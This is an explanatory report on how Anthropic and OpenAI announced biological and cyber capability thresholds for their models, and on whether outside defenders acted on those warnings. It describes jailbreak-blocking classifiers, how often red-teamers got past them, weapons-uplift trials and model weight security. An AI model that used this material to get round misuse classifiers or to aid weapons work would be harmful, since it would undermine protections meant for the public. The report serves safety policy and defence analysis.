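# AI developers' advance warnings of biological and cyber capability, and whether defenders acted on them

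## Capability thresholds, advance signals and how to recognise a response

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, test new models for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks. Both have set capability thresholds in writing, which are the levels of ability that would oblige them to add protection. Since 2025 the two companies have said publicly several times that a model had reached a threshold, might have reached one or soon would. Such a statement is an advance signal if it comes before or at the model's release.

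Advance signals matter outside the companies because a developer can restrict only its own models. Defenders have to catch suspicious DNA orders and repair hospitals' software. They include public agencies, DNA synthesis firms, biosecurity groups, security teams and software maintainers. Defenders acted on a warning only if it caused their response, and judging that depends on what the warning claimed and how much time it left.

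### Why developers set thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under the policy, the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, a principle it later described as "if-then". With this approach, people who disagree about how dangerous future models will be can still agree on what to do if a particular danger turns up. Heavy safeguards also use computing power and block some legitimate research, so a developer has reason to save them for the models that need them.

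OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company closely tracks an ability if it can trace a plausible path from that ability to severe harm and measure progress along the path. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause in the same way or at the same cost with existing tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria in 2025.

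### From test result to safeguard

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force from 14 May 2025, Anthropic fully assesses a model when it is notably more capable than the last model that was fully assessed. "Notably more capable" means either a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Assessors map the likely routes to harm, run tests, and try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could. They test versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might trick the model into compliance or steal it. They also forecast how the results may change before the next round of tests. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and decide whether the model is far enough below the capability threshold.

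Anthropic has promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it cannot show that the model is far enough below that threshold. It then moves to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its parameters, and checks whether the model needs a still higher level.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and has set a score for each that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside specialists. The group weighs all the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of a model, so a low score does not prove that the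 model is below the threshold. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before any formal finding.

Both procedures leave the decisive judgement to the company. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also complains that OpenAI wrote down little about its tests or how sure it has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters to anyone trying to act on an announcement, because outsiders learn the verdict first and have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

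### The threshold definitions

Most of the signals since 2025 are based on four thresholds. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Apply the ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards |
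| High, biology and chemistry (OpenAI, April 2025) | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Put safeguards against misuse in place before external release, and tighten security |
| High, cybersecurity (OpenAI, April 2025) | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
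| Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI, April 2025) | With tools, find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

The two biological thresholds are similar in that both concern uplift for relative beginners. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. Higher thresholds cover novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level in biology, for example, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent.

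In cybersecurity, a High model could multiply familiar kinds of attack, while OpenAI reserves Critical for abilities that create a new type of threat "with no ready precedent". In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model, had not specified the safeguards for one, and expected to revise the framework before building one. It was working on a revision by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still based its explanation of Critical on the 2025 text.

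Anthropic's 2025 policy had no cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations among the abilities that the company would investigate and that might later require stronger safeguards. The biological threshold has since changed. Its nearest equivalent in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections for models at that level whatever its competitors do. It turned its more ambitious measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

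### Forecasts and designations

An advance signal may take the form of a forecast, a precautionary designation or a confirmed designation.

A forecast concerns models that the developer has not yet released. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, although current ones such as o3 remained below that level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that updates to its coding model Codex would reach High in cybersecurity.

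In a precautionary designation, the developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it. A confirmed designation is the developer's own finding that the model does meet the threshold. OpenAI made one on 1 September 2026, when it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

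The categories can overlap. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. That statement concerned an unreleased model, as a forecast does, but it was based on tests of a model that already existed.

A developer needs evidence of a dangerous ability to say that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can say that it cannot rule this out whenever it lacks convincing evidence that the ability is absent. Weak tests can leave it in that position as easily as a strong model can. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards unless it is 95 percent sure that a model is below a threshold, and its experts put the chance that the model has crossed at 10 percent. The company cannot rule out a crossing, even though it estimates that the model is nine times as likely to be below the threshold as above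 it. Anthropic allowed for something like this in its 2025 policy, where it foresaw "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it would still be unable to dismiss the risk.

In biology the doubt is hard to remove. Researchers cannot run the decisive experiment, watching beginners try to make a weapon, so they set harmless laboratory tasks instead. OpenAI conceded in June 2025 that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's advice to a weapon. Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty in February with its threshold for automated AI research, writing that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

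A developer may still be right to act on a claim as weak as "cannot rule out". If there is a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth having when the harm they would prevent is more than ten times the burden they impose. Anthropic acknowledged drawbacks, including extra computing and the occasional blocking of legitimate questions. These are small compared with thousands of deaths, and they are reversible, since Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. It also wanted to practise with the safeguards before it needed them. Commercial motives may play a part, because warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. For defenders, the sensible reading of "cannot rule out" is that the probability has risen, which can justify preparation but does not prove that the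 danger has arrived.

### How much time a warning gives

Lead time is the time between an advance signal and the release of the model it concerns. It may be months for a forecast, but it is zero when a developer announces a designation on release day.

After releasing a model that runs only on servers it controls, a developer can still block requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. These controls do not work reliably for an open-weight model, because users can download its parameters, remove its refusals and run it unmonitored. Defenders therefore have more time to prepare after a closed model is released, until an open-weight model matches its capability.

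Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this delay had averaged about four months since January. It based the figure on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of general ability. An earlier estimate using the same index was three months.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten AISI had measured for most of 2025. The range came from two tests of hacking ability. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20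 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models.

These figures are uncertain. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks without active defenders. It also warned that the range did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Later measurements suggest that the gap may not be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber ability as of 16 October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading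 American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. AISI's results do not apply to biology, for which Epoch AI's general figure is at best a rough guide.

A hypothetical case shows how the two periods add up. On 1 March a developer forecasts that its next model will be able to automate serious cyberattacks, and it releases the model on 1 June. The lead time is three months. If open-weight models take another four to seven months to catch up, they do so between 1 October and 1 January, so defenders have seven to ten months in all:

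window = lead time + open-weight delay = 3 + (4 to 7) = 7 to 10 months

A hospital group that needs nine months to replace its outdated servers would finish on 1 December if it started on the day of the forecast. That is two months late on the short estimate and a month early on the long one. If it waited until 1 May to see whether the forecast held up, it would finish on 1 February, which is late on either estimate. If it had no forecast and started on release day, it would finish the following March, between two and five months late.

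Defenders are still at risk during the window, because attackers may get round a closed model's safeguards, or steal the model, well before an open-weight version exists. AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems", but many defenders lack that access. Developers can reach more of them through trusted access, which means giving vetted defenders abilities that they withhold from the general public.

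### Telling a response from a coincidence

Biosecurity and cybersecurity organisations were busy before any of these warnings, and most of what they did afterwards they might have done anyway. Five tests help to separate a response from a coincidence:

1. The action came after the signal.
2. Its authors cite the signal.
3. It fits the threat that the developer named.
4. It cost money or staff time, or changed a rule.
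5. It was not already under way.

Timing alone is weak evidence that defenders acted on a warning. Developers issue signals every few months, so almost any action follows one of them, and a large programme that appears within days of a warning must have been in preparation beforehand.

A citation is better evidence, provided it cites the developer's warning. AISI wrote that the capability jumps of April 2026 had prompted international warnings about cyber risk. It was crediting the models' capabilities, which its own staff had tested, rather than a developer's announcement. An attack or a news report might equally have prompted people to act. Citations can also overstate or understate a warning's influence, since an agency may add a fashionable warning to a budget request it had already drafted, while a security team may act on a warning and never mention it.

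How well a defensive measure fits a warning depends on the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's biological forecast was about beginners making known agents, so a response might be stricter synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. A general course on AI for laboratory managers would fit poorly.

The hardest thing to establish is often whether work was already under way before the warning. In its June 2025 forecast, OpenAI called for stronger synthesis screening and cited a recent US executive order on the subject. If a US agency tightened screening rules a few months later, the order would explain the change at least as well as the forecast. A warning may still have made an existing project larger or faster, and a revised budget or a deadline brought forward afterwards would be evidence of that.

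A response is stronger evidence that an organisation acted on a warning if the organisation gave something up to make it. A public statement can be written in an afternoon by an organisation that intends to change nothing. Conferences take more effort, but they mostly produce conversation, and the host may be the developer itself. OpenAI, for example, announced a biodefence summit in the same post as its forecast. A budget line takes money from some other purpose, a rule binds people who would rather not follow it, and a change in practice, such as a DNA supplier refusing orders it would once have filled, makes an attack harder. Statements and meetings still have some value as evidence, because they can establish when an organisation knew of a warning and link a later budget to it.

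Intelligence agencies and corporate security teams rarely publish what they have changed, so the lack of a public record is weaker evidence of inaction by them than by a regulator, which has to publish its rules.

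## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. The designation was precautionary and came on release day, so it gave no advance warning. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both written in technical documents in February that such a model was probably near, so close readers of those documents had some notice.

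### The warnings of early 2025

A developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, concluded that the model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay under ASL-2, the company's baseline safeguards. But the model had improved in every area tested, and it helped people do somewhat better on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". This forecast came about three months before Claude Opus 4. It was one sentence on the seventh page of a technical document, and Anthropic said it was sharing the finding to help other developers with their own assessments.

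OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI rated it Medium in biology, one level below High, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that the company's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices do the same, and OpenAI expected them to cross that line soon. It suggested that people outside the industry prepare for much lower informational barriers, for instance by strengthening physical security around materials that could contribute to such threats.

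OpenAI's evidence was mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, a version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62 percent, above the average human score. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the best version scored 28 percent, compared with 42 percent for the median scientist with a doctorate.

In April, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a harder virology exam, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that each question combines text with images and asks which of several statements are true. In the most difficult version, an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent, even on questions in their own specialities, and a leading AI model beat 94 percent of them.

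The result was striking because troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down, and many biologists had assumed that a lack of it would hold beginners back. Still, the VCT is a written exam, and a correct diagnosis of a failed experiment does not give a novice the skill to repeat it properly. The test also could not settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2.

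### How Anthropic reached its decision

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put stronger protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Because Anthropic had been planning the activation before the final tests, the activation is weaker evidence of what Claude Opus 4 could do than the test results are.

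Anthropic tested versions of the model from several points in training and compiled the highest scores any of them achieved. Its Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate team criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts before making its decision.

Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests. A low score lets the company conclude that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't show that the model has crossed it. "Rule-in" tests, which can show this, are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

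Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, whose results were mixed. It did rule out ASL-4 for that model. ASL-4, the next level up, at the time concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic also ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
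| People planning how to acquire a bioweapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for the model working with software tools | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The expert average of 22.1% | Above the cut-off, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
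| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past synthesis screening | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen that evades several screening methods | No complete design |
| Four tests of laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The first virology task is the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, because its score of 83 percent is above the rule-in mark. The results on the 33 knowledge questions are evidence against this. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse on them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model for three days and noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical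 errors that would have stopped many attackers.

### The weapons-acquisition trial

The test closest to the threshold's definition was an uplift trial. Anthropic recruited outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

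The average score was 25 percent (± 13 points) for the control group, 42 percent (± 11) for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent (± 13) for people with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same updated rubric. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

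Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, so Claude Opus 4 was on the safe side of the line. The company nevertheless called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable given the size of the trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the same score of 63 percent would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8:

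63 ÷ 22.5 = 2.8

A difference of two and a half points could easily come from which eight or ten people were chosen. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of a fivefold improvement in this trial, because the control group scored 25 percent and even a perfect plan would score only four times that. The multiplier therefore couldn't be used to show that the model was dangerous, though Anthropic had an alternative criterion for significant added risk, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more.

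Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, which takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory experiment the company tried in 2024. Some of the eight participants used Claude and the rest used only the internet, and Anthropic found no evidence of uplift. But both groups did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, which suggested that the need for tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than people had assumed. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory trial with novices, and the results came out in 2026.

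The planning trial had weaknesses, but other companies had less to offer. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic had evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped beginners write better plans, but much less evidence about whether those beginners could have built anything.

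### Classifiers, monitoring and security

Anthropic expected a novice weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Tricking the model once yields only one answer, so the company concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many questions.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and can block either. To build them, Anthropic divided possible uses into prohibited ones, weapons-related ones that may be legitimate, and plainly harmless ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after checking their organisation and its security.

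Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge that provides some evidence that such classifiers work. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. However, the challenge used earlier classifiers. Those protecting Claude Opus 4 were smaller and were designed to block fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat.

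A separate trial tested how much a jailbreak would help a beginner. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology tried to write a plan for acquiring a virus. The eight who used an unprotected model did significantly better than the eight who had only the internet. The other eight used a protected model with an expert's jailbreak and did no better than the internet group, even though technical problems gave them an extra day. This is encouraging, but the trial tested only one jailbreak, and with groups of eight it could have missed a moderate effect.

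Besides its real-time classifiers, Anthropic runs slower, more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks after they happen. It also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets. Its bug bounty programme pays people who report flaws, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For someone who spends 50 hours finding one, the top reward works out to $520 an hour. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a weakness.

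With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker using one would probably get worse answers than an unprotected model would give. Biosecurity organisations could therefore count on the safeguards to make misuse harder, but had no reason to assume they would prevent it.

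The other half of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the parameters, and staff computers block software that is not on an approved list.

Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's parameters, a control it considered more unusual. Large models take up a lot of storage, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. For example, copying out one terabyte of parameters at one megabyte per second (both figures are invented) would take more than 11 days. In May 2025 the limits were preliminary, and Anthropic hoped to lower them over time until a thief could hardly avoid detection.

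### What ASL-3 left out

The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold concerned all CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not intend them to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula for a nerve agent, or to block jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. Anthropic also had less confidence in its protection against attackers who need only a little advice, or who pursue a kind of weapon it had not focused on. The safeguards did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4.

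The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state hackers who specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to the systems that process the model's parameters or can request temporary access.

Critics accused Anthropic of loosening earlier commitments so that it could meet them. The version of the RSP in force at the launch was eight days old, and its standard did not cover those insiders. Anthropic had also decided for itself that the standard's central phrase, "robust to persistent attempts to misuse", required putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. In the policy, Anthropic had expected that 5 to 10 percent of employees would have to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles.

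In its reports, Anthropic acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, but argued that its policy had always called for proportionate measures that improve with experience. It said that guarding against every unlikely route of attack would not be worthwhile and might take effort away from other safety work. It excluded the most capable state attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. It promised stronger protections against insiders as it prepared for higher safety levels.

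The argument about states is sound for their own weapons programmes, but it does not extend to insiders. An employee who copied the parameters could pass them to anyone, including the relative beginners whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Anthropic considered a theft followed by wide distribution unlikely, and it may well have been right, but it had excluded insiders, the people best placed to carry out such a theft.

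### What outside defenders could use

Other AI developers, such as OpenAI or Google, could have copied much of what Anthropic described. Anthropic explained how it built its classifiers, how it approved access to the model's parameters and how each measure met a requirement of its policy. It published the report partly to help companies with similar problems.

A health agency or a DNA supplier could do far less with the report, which recommends no steps for either. It also withholds the details of the attacks that worried Anthropic most, because publishing them might encourage someone to try. That is a good reason for secrecy, but without those details a health agency could not work out which diseases to prepare for, and a DNA supplier could not tell which orders to check more closely. Either could conclude, at most, that one company now took the risk of AI helping novices seriously enough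 to spend money on preventing it.

The system card came closer to giving DNA suppliers something they could use. Anthropic had asked its models to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would evade suppliers' screening and still assemble correctly. All the models produced designs that either evaded screening or assembled correctly, but none produced a design that did both. A supplier might have taken this as a reason to test its own screening against AI-designed orders, but it would have had to start from scratch, because Anthropic did not publish the designs or say which screening methods they had evaded.

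Anthropic shared its complete assessment, which contained more than it made public, with the organisations that tested its models before release, including the British and American government institutes. The institutes may have passed the findings on to biosecurity officials, but Anthropic's public documents contain no sign that they did.

In September 2025, three and a half months after the activation, Anthropic said more about what governments could do. It welcomed the American government's already announced plans to strengthen synthesis screening and asked for closer cooperation, since intelligence agencies know more than an AI company about who might want a biological weapon. OpenAI had addressed defenders directly in its June biology forecast.

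### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic did not quickly settle whether Claude Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. In August 2025 it released an update, Claude Opus 4.1, and the *Claude 4.1 System Card* divides the biology tests into those meant to rule out ASL-4 and some "additional" automated tests for ASL-3, which suggests that the company had begun to worry more about ASL-4. In September Anthropic still called the activation precautionary, and the Claude Opus 4 family was still the only one covered by the new classifiers.

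Anthropic changed the threshold in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. In its system cards that year, the company assessed models against two chemical and biological (CB) levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1, which replaced the CBRN-3 threshold, concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

Without radiological and nuclear weapons, the name more closely matched what Anthropic had been testing all along. In 2025 Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for these and did not publish the results. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the British and American institutes.

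The change makes it harder to compare warnings from different years. A model that can help a beginner make a small weapon could cross CBRN-3 but not CB-1, because the 2026 wording is narrower. The upper levels do not match exactly either. The 2025 ASL-4 threshold covered any substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, including faster work on existing weapons, while CB-2 covers only new ones. A model that Anthropic places below CB-2 might therefore still have crossed the 2025 ASL-4 threshold.

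## OpenAI's biology forecast and first High designation, June and July 2025

On 18 June 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models would reach High capability in biology. Twenty-nine days later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High. Unlike Anthropic in May, OpenAI also suggested what governments and investors might do to prepare.

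### The forecast

OpenAI reasoned that the abilities that make a model useful to biologists, such as predicting chemical reactions and guiding experiments, could also help people with little expertise recreate known threats, or help skilled people make weapons. An attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, but OpenAI did not regard those barriers as absolute. Its post contained no test results for the coming models. Its assumptions were hard to test, so the company could not say for certain how people would misuse a model. It chose to prepare anyway because it considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

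In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3, the company's reasoning model, to reach High, but OpenAI gave no date. He was worried about beginners copying threats that experts already knew, and did not think models could yet invent new ones. He said the safeguards needed to be close to perfect, and that 99 percent accuracy, or even one error in 100,000, would not be enough.

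Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, used the occasion to argue that the United States should lead in building AI infrastructure worldwide, which would also suit OpenAI's business. The next day, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* that OpenAI expected some models to reach its highest risk tier, but OpenAI expected them to reach High, which is below Critical.

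### What OpenAI would do and what it asked of others

Most of the post was about OpenAI's own products. The company would train its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to give only general answers on "dual-use" subjects, such as virology, that can be applied to both medicine and weapons. Monitoring systems on all products with its leading models would block suspicious answers and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI could then suspend the user's account or, in extreme cases, tell the police.

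OpenAI was also paying for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Few people know both biology and how to trick a language model, so it paired specialists from the two fields. It protected its models' parameters from theft with access controls, limits on outgoing data and a programme to catch dishonest insiders. OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to o3 and other models below High, which gave it time to fix problems in its review process.

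For everyone else, the post had four suggestions:

- stronger synthesis screening;
- earlier detection of new pathogens;
- infrastructure hardened against biological threats;
- investment in biosecurity innovations.

OpenAI also hoped that founders would start biosecurity companies, predicted that investors would find them profitable, and promised to help. It had good reason to look beyond its own models, because other developers might take fewer precautions and OpenAI thought the world might soon have both widely available AI help with biology and easier access to synthesis tools.

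OpenAI did not give dates, sums of money or responsible agencies for its suggestions, or say which infrastructure it meant. A DNA supplier reading the post would not have learned which orders to check more closely, or by when.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent combined deep research, the web-searching feature that OpenAI had rated Medium in February, with a tool that operates a browser, and it could also run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the product on 17 July, acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, so the High designation was precautionary. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT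 Agent has the ability to aid*).

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the edge of High and that the new model was slightly better. Several minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold. A company that considered only the size of the latest improvement might not notice that its model had crossed the threshold.

The test results fit that description. Most of them come from versions of the model without its usual refusals.

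| Test | Point of comparison | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions about virology experiments that went wrong | Average human score of 40% | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert score of 42% | The best of the models tested, but below the median expert |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for a scientist at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
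| 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test | o3 usually fails them | Failed them too |
| 10 very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | o3 averages 1.5 correct | 4 correct |
| A computer exercise in obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control | Full completion | Partly successful |

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, ran the last three. Eight of its staff used the model and found it about as good as o3 overall, but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to an attacker.

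The score of four out of ten suggests an improvement over o3, but the test was small. A model with o3's average, a 15 percent chance of getting each question right, would get at least four right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that were easier to answer by searching, so the result is better evidence of where the model had improved than of how much.

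OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unprotected version of the model. They rated its factual answers close to an expert's and thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. They expected it to help graduate students and scientists from other fields most, provided they already had laboratory experience, which places them somewhat above the novices the High designation concerns. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months.

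OpenAI ran a trial with novices, but it cannot settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the participants used the product with its safeguards on. They had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with ChatGPT agent. The average score on abrin was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it. On anthrax the averages were 37.8 and 36.9 percent. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The result is mildly reassuring about the product with safeguards, but the trial did not measure what the model could do without them.

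The website AI Lab Watch concluded in its review *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed much like o3 and other earlier models. OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model, as High, and again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

### The safeguards and their tests

Two monitors checked all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages, tool results and final answers. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then assigned the flagged material to a threat category, if any applied, and determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI also used account bans, rewards for selected researchers who found universal jailbreaks, and a team to fix weaknesses quickly. It was preparing trusted access for vetted researchers in biodefence and the life sciences, who would get detailed answers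 on dual-use subjects but no help with weapons.

The fast classifier caught 96 percent of biology-related material. The reasoning monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a set of difficult examples. That is well short of the near perfection Heidecke had asked for in June, though he was talking about the whole system, and the examples included attacks that had already beaten an earlier version of the monitor. An attacker would also have to get past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, assumed that making a weapon would take weeks or months of persistent questioning.

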